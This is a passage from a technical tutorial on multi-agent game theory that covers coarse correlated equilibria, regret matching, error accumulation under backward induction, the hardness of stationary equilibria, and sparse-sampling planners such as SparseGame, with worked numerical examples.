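| First | opera | $2q_{OO} + q_{FF} \ge 2(q_{OO} + q_{FO})$ | $q_{FF} \ge 2q_{FO}$ |
| First | football | $2q_{OO} + q_{FF} \ge q_{OF} + q_{FF}$ | $2q_{OO} \ge q_{OF}$ |
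| Second | opera | $q_{OO} + 2q_{FF} \ge q_{OO} + q_{OF}$ | $2q_{FF} \ge q_{OF}$ |
| Second | football | $q_{OO} + 2q_{FF} \ge 2(q_{FO} + q_{FF})$ | $q_{OO} \ge 2q_{FO}$ |

The probabilities must also be nonnegative and sum to 1. Many tables satisfy these constraints, and the program can pick one by maximising an objective. Maximising the payoff of the worse-off player gives $q_{OO} = q_{FF} = 1/2$. A coin toss then decides which event both players attend, and each has an expected payoff of 1.5. None of the three Nash equilibria gives both players that much.

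With two actions per player, every CCE is also a correlated equilibrium, because a player who decides on "always opera" only changes its behaviour when the plan says football. With three or more actions, a CCE can recommend actions that make little sense. Suppose the first player chooses top, middle or bottom and the second chooses left or right, with these payoffs for the first player:

| | Left | Right |
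|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | 1 |
| **Middle** | 3 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 4 |

The second player always gets 0. A plan that picks (middle, left) or (bottom, right) with equal probability gives the first player 3.5. Always playing top would give the first player 2.5, and always playing either of the other two actions would give less, so the plan is a CCE. But middle gives the first player 1 less than top whatever the second player does, so a player told to play middle should switch. A program can rule this out by requiring a correlated equilibrium. This is still a linear program, but with five actions it has 20 incentive conditions per player instead of five.

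With two players and five actions each, the program for a CCE has 25 unknowns and ten incentive conditions. With ten players there are only 50 conditions, but nearly 9.8 million unknowns, one for each joint action. (Some learning algorithms avoid listing them all, as a later section explains.)

### Regret matching

Alternatively, simulated players can learn the solution by playing the stage game against each other many times. Hart and Mas-Colell introduced one of the simplest ways to do this, regret matching, in 2000. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (Becker and Sunberg, 2025) describes the following version.

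1. In the first round, every player chooses each of its actions with equal probability.
2. After each round, every player calculates how much more each action would have earned, on average, than the probabilities it actually used. It adds this difference, which may be negative, to a running total for the action, called its cumulative regret.
3. In the next round, it plays each action with probability proportional to its cumulative regret, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, it again plays all actions equally often.
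4. After $T$ rounds, the program averages the probabilities from all rounds.

Here are the first nine rounds in state $y$. The regrets are the cumulative totals after the round, for the first and second action.

| Round | Row plays first action | Column plays first action | Row's regrets | Column's regrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.25, 0.75 | −2.25, 0.25 |
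| 3 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.50, 1.00 | −2.00, 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.50, 1.00 | −1.00, 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −2.50, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −3.50, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.80 | −2.10, 1.00 | 1.20, −0.55 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.10, 1.00 | 1.20, −1.55 |
| 9 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.90, 1.00 | 1.20, −2.55 |

In the second round, for instance, the row player always plays its first action and the column player always plays its second, so the row player gets 0. The row player's second action would have earned 1, so that action's total rises from −0.25 to 0.75.

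In equilibrium, both players use the first action a third of the time. The probabilities in a single round approximate this poorly, but their averages over the rounds are better. After nine rounds, the average probability of the first action is 0.19 for the row player and 0.37 for the column player. The best reply to the column player's average earns the row player 0.73, and the best reply to the row player's average holds the row player to 0.39. The difference of 0.34 is the sum of the two players' largest average regrets, 1.9/9 and 1.2/9.

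For a player with $A$ actions and payoffs in a range of width $\Delta$, the average regret for any action after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{\Delta\sqrt{A}}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

To prove this, we bound the sum of the squares of the positive cumulative regrets. If an action has a positive regret $R$ and the round adds $x$, its term in the sum grows by at most $2Rx + x^2$. If $R$ is negative or zero, its term grows by at most $x^2$. The $2Rx$ terms add up to zero because the player chose its probabilities in proportion to the positive regrets, and the average of $x$ under those probabilities is zero. If no regret is positive, there are no such terms. Each $x^2$ is at most $\Delta^2$, so the sum grows by at most $A\Delta^2$ per round. After $T$ rounds no regret can exceed $\Delta\sqrt{AT}$, and dividing by $T$ gives the bound.

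In state $y$ the range is 2, so the bound after nine rounds is 0.94. The larger of the two actual regrets is 0.21. The bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.01 after 80,000 rounds, and each further digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many rounds.

The guarantee that low regret gives depends on the game. In a two-player zero-sum game, if neither player's average regret exceeds $\varepsilon$, the averaged strategies form a $2\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. The row player's best reply to the column player's average strategy earns at most $\varepsilon$ more than the average payoff over all rounds, and the column player's best reply to the row player's average strategy leaves the row player at most $\varepsilon$ below that payoff. Neither player can therefore gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by deviating.

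In a general-sum game, low regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). To follow it, the players use shared randomness to pick one of the $T$ rounds at random, and each player then uses their action probabilities from that round. A player who instead plays a fixed action gains exactly that action's average regret. Garrido-Merchán notes that people often say this kind of learning reaches correlated equilibria, which is a stronger result than it guarantees.

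The players have to follow the shared plan together rather than each playing its own average separately. Suppose they spend half the rounds together at the opera and half together at the football. If they pick one of these rounds at random and both follow it, each expects 1.5. If each player tosses its own coin instead, they miss each other half the time and each expects only 0.75. Either player could then get 1 by always going to its favourite event, so the separate coin tosses are not an equilibrium.

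Linear programming is usually better for a small payoff table because it gives an exact answer. Regret matching becomes attractive when the table is large and an approximate answer is enough. It can also reuse work from a similar stage game, such as the one at the same state with one fewer step remaining. Becker and Sunberg start the new run from the old regrets and include the old rounds in the average. With four actions, a payoff range of 1 and 10,000 new rounds, the bound on average regret from a fresh start is 0.02. Adding 10,000 old rounds lowers it to 0.0151, if no payoff differs by more than 0.001 between the two games and the program has saved the old regrets exactly.

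### How solver errors add up

Golowich shows that if the solver returns an $\varepsilon$-CCE of every stage game, the backward method's error grows at most linearly with the number of steps. With $h$ steps left, no player can gain more than $h\varepsilon$ by deviating, whatever the current state.

With one step left, this is the definition of an $\varepsilon$-CCE. Now assume it for $h-1$ steps, and let player $i$ ignore the plan, starting with action $b$ in state $s$. Once play reaches the next state $s'$, the player can expect at most $V_i[s',h-1] + (h-1)\varepsilon$ from the rest of the game. Its total return is therefore at most

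$$\sum_a q(a)\,Q_i[s,h](b,a_{-i}) + (h-1)\varepsilon \;\le\; V_i[s,h] + \varepsilon + (h-1)\varepsilon \;=\; V_i[s,h] + h\varepsilon.$$

The inequality holds because $q$ is an $\varepsilon$-CCE of the stage game. Over the whole game, a player can gain at most $H\varepsilon$ by deviating, and the same argument works for $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibria. The proof requires $V_i$ to be player $i$'s return from the approximate solutions that the players will follow. If a program stored approximate strategies but carried back the exact value of each zero-sum game, the mismatch would add a further error.

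The bound can't be improved in general. Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma 20 times, regardless of their actions. Mutual cooperation is a 2-Nash equilibrium of every stage game, so a solver with $\varepsilon = 2$ may return it each time. A player who defects throughout while the other cooperates gains 2 at every step, or 40 in total, which is exactly $H\varepsilon$.

Regret matching can need many rounds when the horizon is long. To keep the total gain below $\delta$, each stage game needs an error of at most $\delta/H$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the payoffs at the start of the game can have a range of $H$, so the bound guarantees this error after $AH^4/\delta^2$ rounds. With 20 steps, five actions and $\delta = 1$, which is 5% of the largest possible return, each such stage game takes 800,000 rounds under the bound. Doubling the horizon multiplies this number by 16. The actual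 regret is often far below the bound, so a program should measure it and stop once it is small enough. An exact linear program avoids the problem.

Small solver errors are also harmless only if all players use the same solution, which is harder to ensure when their payoff estimates differ.

### Why it helps to let policies change over time

The backward method produces a separate rule for each number of steps left. In a discounted game without a last step, a stationary policy would take less memory because it uses the same rule at every step. Stationary policies are easy to compute for one player, but with several players they can be far harder to find than policies that change over time, even if we only want a CCE.

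Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2022 that finding an approximate stationary CCE in a stochastic game is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PPAD. This holds even with only two players, who take turns, and with the discount factor and the permitted error fixed as constants. If the policy may change from step to step, a program can cut the game off after enough steps, as described earlier, and find an approximate CCE by backward induction in polynomial time.

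A CCE loses its advantage when players take turns, because only one player has a choice in each state and there is nothing to correlate. Golowich shows how to turn any stationary CCE of such a game into a stationary Nash equilibrium with the same error. Players also take turns in the game with states A and B, where value iteration cycled forever, so that example left open whether the difficulty came only from the way control passes between the players.

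It does not, according to *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, July 2026). The paper studies two-player games in which both players' actions affect the rewards but one player, the controller, determines all the transitions. Correlation can matter in these games, and a stationary CCE need not reduce to a Nash equilibrium. Finding a stationary CCE is still PPAD-complete, even with two actions per player.

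Their proof builds a game that simulates a logic circuit. Each wire $v$ has its own state, in which both players choose 0 or 1. The controller earns 1 when the other player chooses 1, and the other player earns 1 for matching the controller. The wire counts as 0 if the other player chooses 1 with probability at most 1/4, as 1 if that probability is at least 3/4, and as undecided in between.

The construction makes $v$ the negation of another wire $u$ by having the controller's action 0 lead from $v$ to the state for $u$, and action 1 to a final state worth 1/2. It uses $\gamma = 1/16$ and multiplies returns by $1-\gamma$, so values lie between 0 and 1. If $u$ is 0, its state is worth at most 19/64 to the controller, so the controller prefers the final state and plays 1 at $v$. If $u$ is 1, its state is worth at least 45/64, so the controller plays 0. The other player copies the controller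 in both cases, so $v$ takes the opposite value to $u$. Similar constructions give the other gates.

Loops make the problem hard. If a wire is its own negation, it can be neither 0 nor 1, so a stationary policy has to leave it undecided. One such loop is easy to resolve, but a circuit can have thousands that affect one another, and finding values that satisfy all the gates at once is PPAD-complete. Backward induction avoids this problem because the choice at a wire with $h$ steps left depends on choices with $h-1$ steps left, which the program has already computed. The value of a wire that negates itself alternates between 0 and 1 from one step to the next.

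Part of the theorem originally rested on an unproved assumption, the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture (PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proofs"). Farina and colleagues assume it only when the limit applies to a player's average gain over a given distribution of start states and the permitted error is constant. They prove hardness without it if the permitted error in that average shrinks polynomially as the game grows, or if no player may gain more than a small constant from *any* start state. The results of Daskalakis and colleagues divide in the same way.

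The averaging makes the conjecture necessary. The average gain can be small even when there are large errors in a few states, so some of the circuit's gates may fail at the equilibrium. The conjecture is that finding values for the wires remains PPAD-hard even if a small constant fraction of the gates may fail. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) states it for gates that add, subtract, scale and compare numbers, while Farina and colleagues use logic gates. Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2026) proved several such versions equivalent in *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles*.

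OpenAI has since proved a stronger form of the conjecture in a manuscript dated 25 September 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Lance Fortnow's website, lists it as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". The constant-error results therefore no longer depend on a conjecture, although *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) still stated one of its results conditionally in October.

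Stationary policies are easier to compute in zero-sum games, where Shapley's iteration works well unless $\gamma$ is extremely close to 1. In 2023 Golowich called that case a major open problem, even for players who take turns. The best algorithm known at the time took time exponential in about the square root of the number of states. OpenAI's October 2026 release includes much faster, quasipolynomial algorithms for stochastic games.

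For general-sum games with a single controller, Farina and colleagues point out another way to avoid the difficulty. The players draw one shared random number before the game, use it to pick a stationary policy for each of them, and follow those policies throughout. No-regret learning, the family of methods that includes regret matching, finds a CCE of this kind efficiently because only the controller affects how often play visits each state. The players have to remember the random number because their actions in different states can be correlated.

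## Replacing exact expectations with sampled next states

At every state of the game, FiniteVI fills in each entry of a backup matrix by summing over all possible next states. Players about to move need only the action probabilities at their current state. They can estimate these from a look-ahead tree that includes a few randomly sampled next states for each joint action. Kearns, Mansour and Ng introduced this method for a single player in 1999, and Kearns, Mansour and Singh extended it to stochastic games a year later.

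### A look-ahead tree for one player

Suppose a single player has $A$ actions and wants to look $H$ steps ahead. The algorithm draws $m$ next states for each action from the generative model and repeats this at every sampled state until it has built a tree $H$ levels deep. It then computes values from the leaves back to the root. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the average value of its $m$ sampled next states, and a state's value is that of its best action. The player takes the action with the highest value at the root, observes the next state and builds a new tree from there.

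The tree has about $(Am)^H$ endpoints, and $m$ doesn't have to grow with the number of states, because the algorithm only estimates averages.

Each estimate has two sources of error. The average over $m$ draws differs from the true expectation by at most some $\lambda$, and the values being averaged are also estimates, from deeper in the tree. Without discounting, an estimate with $h$ levels below it can be off by up to $h\lambda$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ and rewards of at most 1, the total error is at most $\lambda/(1-\gamma)$, plus $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ for the rewards beyond the end of the tree.

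Kearns, Mansour and Ng prove that with large enough $m$ and $H$, the player loses at most $\varepsilon$ compared with an optimal policy. Their formulas for $m$ and $H$ don't involve the number of states, but they give enormous trees. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a permitted loss of 1 (a tenth of the largest possible return), the tree is 79 levels deep and needs about $5.5 \times 10^{10}$ draws per action. It has roughly $10^{872}$ endpoints, far more than the $10^{500}$ states in the game with 500 agents.

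Some of this growth is unavoidable. Kearns, Mansour and Ng consider a problem whose states form a binary tree. Each of the two actions leads deterministically to a different branch, and a single leaf, chosen at random, gives a reward. A planner can do well only if it finds that leaf, which takes on the order of $2^H$ queries. With $H = 20$ there are 1,048,576 leaves, so a planner that checks 100,000 of them finds the reward less than 10% of the time.

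The earlier combination lock could be solved with 80 simulator queries because it had only 40 states. In the binary tree, every sequence of actions leads to a new state, so a planner can't reuse earlier results and needs many queries to search through the sequences. Better sampling can't remove that search, since the transitions aren't random.

### SparseGame

With several players, taking the best action at each sampled state no longer makes sense, so SparseGame solves an estimated stage game there. The algorithm requires the immediate payoffs, a generative model and a Nash selection function $f$. Let $T$ be the number of steps after the current one, so a game of $H$ steps starts with $T = H-1$. For two players, SparseGame$(s,T)$ runs as follows.

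1. If $T=0$, apply $f$ to the immediate payoffs at $s$. Return the action probabilities $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and each player's expected payoff under them.
2. Otherwise, draw $m$ next states $s'_1,\dots,s'_m$ for every joint action $a$.
3. Call SparseGame$(s'_\ell, T-1)$ for each of these states and keep the values $\hat V_i[s'_\ell,T-1]$ that it returns for the two players.
4. Estimate each entry of the backup matrices as
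$$\hat Q_i[s,T](a) = r_i(s,a) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \hat V_i[s'_\ell,T-1].$$
5. Apply $f$ to the two estimated matrices. Return $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the values $\hat V_i[s,T] = \hat Q_i[s,T](\alpha,\beta)$.

The only change from FiniteVI is in step 4, where an average over $m$ draws replaces the sum over all next states. SparseGame doesn't store a policy, so the players run it again in every state they reach, with $T$ reduced by one, and each uses its own half of the result. They must all use the same random draws, for reasons the next section explains.

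*Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024) builds similar sampled trees for games in which players see only part of the state.

### The two-step example with five draws

In the earlier zero-sum example, the players choose at $s$ and then play a last step in $x$, worth 1/2 to the row player, or in $y$, worth 2/3. Matching choices lead to $x$ with probability 0.8, and differing choices lead to $y$ with probability 0.8. SparseGame doesn't know these probabilities. With $m=5$ it draws five next states for each of the four joint actions, and one run might go like this:

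| Joint action | Draws of $x$ | Draws of $y$ | Estimated entry | Exact entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, first | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.533 |
| First, second | 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.633 |
| Second, first | 1 | 4 | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| Second, second | 3 | 2 | 0.567 | 0.533 |

The estimated backup matrix is therefore

$$\hat Q_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.6 \\ 0.633 & 0.567 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the game's equilibrium, the row player uses its first action with probability 0.4, and the column player uses its own first action with probability 0.2. The row player's estimated value is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.633 = 0.58.

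The exact value is 0.583, so the estimate is very close. The action probabilities are much less accurate, since both players should use each action half the time. Small errors in the entries can change an equilibrium a lot, so the theory bounds how much a player could gain by deviating instead of the error in the probabilities. A later section calculates that gain for this example.

The standard error of one entry is 0.03 with five draws and 0.003 with 500. With five draws, about 10% of runs produce an estimated matrix that has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises, although the exact matrix has no such equilibrium.

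### How many draws are enough

Kearns, Mansour and Singh prove the following theorem for two players with $n$ actions each. If

$$m > c\left(\frac{T^3}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{T}{\varepsilon} + T\log\frac{n}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

for a certain constant $c$, then playing according to SparseGame is $2T\varepsilon$-Nash from every start state. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula.

The algorithm adds up rewards, but the proof requires returns of at most 1, so we first rescale the rewards. For example, with four steps and rewards between 0 and 1, we divide every reward by four. A gain of 0.1 on the new scale is then a gain of 0.4 in the original sum.

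**Equilibria of an estimated matrix.** Suppose every entry of the estimated matrices $\hat M_1$ and $\hat M_2$ is within $\Delta$ of the corresponding entry of the true matrices $M_1$ and $M_2$, and $(\alpha,\beta)$ is an equilibrium of the estimated game. Each player's expected payoff is a weighted average of matrix entries, so the estimated payoff is always within $\Delta$ of the true one. If the row player switches to other probabilities, its estimated payoff can't rise. Its true payoff can rise by at most $2\Delta$, because it may be up to $\Delta$ below the estimate before the switch and up to $\Delta$ above it afterwards. The same argument works for the column player, so $(\alpha,\beta)$ is a $2\Delta$-Nash equilibrium of the true game.

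The factor of 2 is necessary. If a player's two actions have true values of 0.5 and 0.7 but both are estimated at 0.6, $f$ may select the worse one. The player could then gain 0.2 by switching, although each estimate is off by only 0.1. In the two-step example, no entry is off by more than 1/30, so neither player can gain more than 1/15 by deviating.

**Accuracy of the estimates.** Let $V_i[s,T]$ be player $i$'s true expected return from state $s$ when both players follow SparseGame. The argument below works if the program draws the samples for each state and $T$ only once and reuses them in later calls. Otherwise $f$ might select the opera in one call and football in the next, and the true return would be an average of the two and not close to either estimate.

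We want to show that $\hat V_i[s,T]$ is within $\lambda T$ of $V_i[s,T]$, except with small probability $\delta_T$. At the last step the algorithm uses exact payoffs, so $\delta_0 = 0$.

For larger $T$, the estimated entry for one joint action has two sources of error. The first is sampling: an average of the true values of the $m$ sampled states would differ from the expected value by more than $\lambda$ with probability at most $e^{-\lambda^2 m}$. The second is that the algorithm averages estimates of these values. Each estimate is within $\lambda(T-1)$ of the true value except with probability at most $\delta_{T-1}$, so all $m$ are this accurate except with probability at most $m\delta_{T-1}$. If both bounds hold, the total error is at most $\lambda T$.

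There are $n^2$ joint actions, and the estimates must be good for all of them. The probability of failure therefore satisfies

$$\delta_T = n^2\left(m\,\delta_{T-1} + e^{-\lambda^2 m}\right) \le (n^2m)^T\, n^2 e^{-\lambda^2 m}.$$

The factor $(n^2m)^T$ is the number of endpoints in the tree. As $m$ increases, the exponential shrinks much faster than this factor grows, so $\delta_T$ is tiny once $\lambda^2 m$ is somewhat larger than $T\log(n^2m)$. Kearns, Mansour and Singh choose $\lambda = \varepsilon/(2T)$, which makes $m$ proportional to $T^3/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The expected error of each matrix is then at most $\varepsilon$.

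With an error of $\varepsilon$ in the matrices, a player can gain at most $2\varepsilon$ by deviating at a step. As with solver errors, these gains add up over the game. The last step contributes nothing because its payoffs are exact, so the total is at most $2T\varepsilon$.

### What the guarantee costs

Kearns, Mansour and Singh put the running time at $m^T$. This leaves out the joint actions. SparseGame makes $m$ recursive calls for each of $n^2$ joint actions, so the tree has

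$$(n^2m)^T$$

endpoints, and the factor $(n^2m)^T$ in their own bound on $\delta_T$ reflects this.

In a game of four steps ($T=3$) with two actions per player and a permitted gain of 0.1 on the rescaled returns, setting $2T\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives $\varepsilon = 1/60$. Even if the unknown constant $c$ is 1, the theorem requires about 505,000 draws per joint action, and the tree has about $8 \times 10^{18}$ endpoints. At a billion endpoints per second, computing the first move would take about 260 years. The explicit constants in the proof are larger and give about $10^7$ draws per joint action.

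The tree is manageable only if both $m$ and $T$ are small. With two actions per player, its size is:

| Draws per joint action | $T=1$ | $T=3$ | $T=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 8,000 | 3.2 million |
| 50 | 200 | 8 million | $3.2 \times 10^{11}$ |
| 500,000 | 2 million | $8 \times 10^{18}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{31}$ |

Five actions per player, five draws and $T=3$ already give about 2 million endpoints. Sampling also doesn't reduce the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of players.

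### Small samples in practice

Programs that use sparse sampling therefore take far fewer draws than the theorems require and give up the guarantee. Lanctot, Saffidine and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search* on four turn-based two-player games of chance: Pig, EinStein Würfelt Nicht!, Can't Stop and Ra. Their error bound is similar to the one above. With two actions and three levels, it requires about 73,000 draws per action for 95% confidence that the error is at most 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. When they tuned their programs for playing strength, between 1 and 30 draws worked best.

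With 200 milliseconds per move, the sampling programs beat otherwise identical programs that considered every chance outcome. One of them won 85% of its games of Can't Stop. All the programs searched to a limited depth and evaluated the positions there with a hand-made formula, so sampling may have helped by leaving time to look further ahead.

Lanctot and colleagues also solved Pig exactly, which let them measure errors directly. Sampling made the estimated values less accurate, with a mean squared error of 95 to 100, compared with 88 to 91 without it. But the moves chosen were just as good, with an average loss of 0.52 to 0.56, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 without sampling. A program can choose well with poor estimates if they rank the actions roughly correctly. This is less reassuring when players move simultaneously, because the right probabilities depend on the sizes of the payoffs as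 well as their order. Win rates against particular programs are also weak evidence of how much a perfect opponent could gain.

More draws can't correct an inaccurate simulator. Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, 2025) tested single-player sparse sampling in a grid world with slippery ice and holes, looking three steps ahead with 50 draws per action. With an accurate simulator, the average return was 0.249. When the simulator overstated the chance of moving in the intended direction next to a hole by 0.2, the return fell to 0.123. Their more cautious method raised it to 0.171 by replacing each average with the lowest average possible if the true probabilities differ from the simulator's by up to a given amount. However, the method's tree grows as quickly with the horizon as that of ordinary sparse sampling, and they describe this as a severe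 limit on its use.

### Reusing draws and sampling less at depth

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to merge repeated states. If two branches reach the same state with the same number of steps left, the program can solve it once and use the result in both places. Kearns, Mansour and Ng point out that no level of the tree then has more nodes than there are reachable states. Merging works equally well with simultaneous moves, and it makes the program reuse its draws, as the argument above requires. In the two-step example, it reduces the 20 calls at the last step to two, one for $x$ and one for $y$. In the game with 500 agents, states repeat so rarely that merging removes almost no calls.

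In a discounted problem, the program can also take fewer draws deeper in the tree, where errors matter less. Kearns, Mansour and Ng suggest $\gamma^{2i}m$ draws per action at depth $i$, which reduces the running time to its square root with little extra error. With this reduction, the earlier tree with $10^{872}$ endpoints would still have about $10^{436}$. Without discounting, an error at the last sampled level counts as much as one at the root, so this argument for fewer draws does not apply.

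### Concentrating on promising actions

A single player can save draws by ignoring actions that already look bad. UCT, a popular tree search algorithm, repeatedly samples the action with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the average so far plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Grill, Domingues and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games*, note that UCT works well in many applications, but in some problems the number of draws it needs grows faster than exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$. TrailBlazer, from *Blazing the trails before beating the path* (2026), has a guaranteed limit on its draws that depends on how many nodes of the tree are nearly optimal, so it saves the most when few lines of play are close to the best.

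When players move simultaneously, a low payoff isn't a reason to stop sampling a joint action, because an equilibrium also depends on the payoffs of joint actions that aren't played in it. But extra draws are more useful for some joint actions than for others. Checking a candidate equilibrium requires only its own payoffs and those a player could reach by deviating alone. If there are two players with five actions each, and the candidate uses one action for each player, these are the payoffs of 9 of the 25 joint actions. The program still needs rough estimates of the other 16 to find a good candidate.

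### Pruning with bounds

Pruning skips parts of the tree that can't affect the decision. Lanctot and colleagues illustrate this with a move that has three equally likely outcomes, each worth between −10 and 10. If the first outcome is worth 2, the move is worth at most (2 + 10 + 10)/3 ≈ 7.3. If the second is worth −9, that maximum falls to (2 − 9 + 10)/3 = 1, and a player who already has an alternative worth 4 can skip the third outcome. Pruning a sampled tree this way gives the same answer as searching the full sampled tree.

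This doesn't carry over directly to simultaneous moves. Consider a zero-sum stage game with these payoffs for the row player, where the program has not yet sampled $z$, which is between 0 and 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & z \end{pmatrix}$$

If the column player could see the row player's choice before replying, the first row would be worth 0.2 and the second at most 0.1, so the program could skip $z$. But if the players choose simultaneously, $z$ can matter a great deal. With $z = 0$, the row player should always choose the first row, and the game is worth 0.2. With $z = 1$, the row player should choose the second row about 31% of the time, and the game is worth 0.45.

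Bounds can still rule out an entire action if another action is better against every choice by the opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector. Once each of a player's payoffs is known to within less than 0.25, the bounds show that defecting is better in both cases. The program can then drop cooperation for that player, along with every joint action in which that player cooperates. This never removes a Nash equilibrium, even in a general-sum game, but it rules out nothing if every action is a best reply to some choice by the opponent.

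### Better guarantees from multilevel sampling and smoothing

In a discounted problem, a plain sampled tree needs more draws at each level and more levels as the permitted error $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The total number of draws is about $(1/\varepsilon)^{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, which grows faster than any polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. Kearns, Mansour and Ng asked whether some algorithm needs only a number of draws polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, which their lower bound does not rule out when the discount factor is fixed.

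*Nonlinear Monte Carlo methods with polynomial runtime for Bellman equations* (Beck, Jentzen and colleagues, 2023) gives a sampling method for a single player with finitely many actions. The method writes the value of a long look-ahead as the value of a short one plus a series of corrections, each of which is the effect of looking one step further. Short look-aheads take little computation, so the method averages many of them. The later corrections take a lot of computation to sample but are small, so it needs only a few samples of each.

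With one action and four levels, for example, the method might average 10,000 samples at the level that needs the least computation, then 1,000, 100 and 10 at the next three. This takes about 88,000 draws in total, whereas a plain tree with 10,000 draws at every level would take $10^{16}$.

The theorem requires more samples than this example uses. For four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, each level needs at least 6,400 times as many samples as the next. Even with the best choice of this ratio, the constants in the proof give a running time that grows like $1/\varepsilon$ to a power of at least 150. The result settles the theoretical question but doesn't guarantee a fast program.

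The general form of the theorem also seems to cover zero-sum games with simultaneous moves. It applies to any rule for combining values as long as changing each input by at most $\Delta$ changes the output by at most $\Delta$. The value of a zero-sum matrix game has this property, as Shapley's proof showed. In a general-sum game, a tiny change in the payoffs can make $f$ select a different equilibrium with very different values, so the theorem doesn't apply.

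An alternative is to change the problem slightly so that the best action never switches abruptly. Grill and colleagues, who first presented their method in 2019, give players a small bonus for randomising. In place of the maximum over $K$ action values $Q(a)$, a state's value becomes

$$\lambda \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(a)/\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ now sets the size of the bonus. This exceeds the maximum by at most $\lambda\log K$, or 0.16 for five actions and $\lambda = 0.1$.

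The smoothed value has no corners, so a straight-line approximation is accurate near any point. The SmoothCruiser algorithm first makes a rough estimate of every action's value. It then samples one action, with probabilities given by the slope of the smoothed function at that estimate, and follows only that action to correct the result. If $\lambda = 0.1$ and the vector of rough estimates is within 0.03 of the true one, the straight-line approximation is off by at most 0.009. Estimating every action to within 0.009 would take about 11 times as many draws as estimating it to within 0.03.

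The number of samples SmoothCruiser needs grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, up to logarithmic factors, for single-player problems and turn-based zero-sum games. *Second-Order Smooth Planning with Optimal-Transport Bellman Smoothing* (Dam, 2026) reduces this to $1/\varepsilon^3$ by replacing the straight-line approximation with a curved one. Dam also states that no polynomial bound is known without smoothing, which overlooks the result of Beck and colleagues. Meunier, Reisinger and Zhang (2025) credit that result in *Efficient Learning for Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes via Multilevel Monte Carlo* and combine multilevel sampling with smoothing to handle infinitely many actions. In their experiments, the version with polynomial sample complexity could become numerically unstable as the number of levels grew.

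These requirements are for a fixed amount of smoothing. Getting close to the original problem also requires shrinking $\lambda$, which increases the constants in the bounds.

Smoothing may also work for zero-sum games with simultaneous moves. If both players receive the bonus for randomising, each stage game has a single equilibrium, which changes gradually with the payoffs. The slope of the game's value with respect to a joint action's payoff is the probability of that joint action, so the program could sample one joint action to follow, just as SmoothCruiser samples one action. Neither Grill and colleagues nor Dam proves this case. In general-sum games, a small bonus can still leave several equilibria, and the selected one can change abruptly.

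## Why all players must act on the same samples

Kearns and colleagues require both players to take their strategies from the same run of the SparseGame algorithm, with the same random draws. If each player runs its own copy, their estimates differ slightly, and the selection function $f$ may pick a different equilibrium for each. Taking more draws does not always prevent this.

### Two runs that disagree

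In the earlier example of an evening at the opera or the football, the expected payoffs are (2, 1) if both players go to the opera, (1, 2) if both go to the football, and 0 otherwise. To give SparseGame something to estimate, suppose that players who spend the evening together both receive the same random bonus in the next and last step. The bonus is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and its average of 0.5 is already included in the payoffs above.

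SparseGame estimates the average bonus for each event from $m$ draws. Meeting at either event is an equilibrium of the estimated game regardless of the draws, because a player who goes alone gets nothing. Let $f$ select the event with the larger estimated total payoff. The true totals are both 3, so the choice depends only on sampling noise, and $f$ selects each event in half of all runs. Even with a million draws per joint action, one estimate of the average bonus is still larger than the other, typically by about 0.0004.

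In a common run, the players always go to the same event, and player 1 expects 1.5. Independent runs have the same effect as the separate coin tosses described earlier: player 1 expects only 0.75 and could raise this to 1 by always going to the opera. This gain of 0.25 per evening, or 5 over 20 such evenings, is the same for every $m$, whereas by the theorem for common runs, the possible gain shrinks towards zero as $m$ grows.

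A fixed preference for the opera would solve the problem in this game but not in others. Suppose $f$ selects the opera whenever it is an equilibrium, but player 1 gets nothing from the opera even when player 2 is there too. Whether the opera counts as an equilibrium then depends on noise. If it counts as one in half of all runs and the players' runs are independent, player 1's expected payoff is 0.25, but player 1 could get 0.5 by always going to the football.

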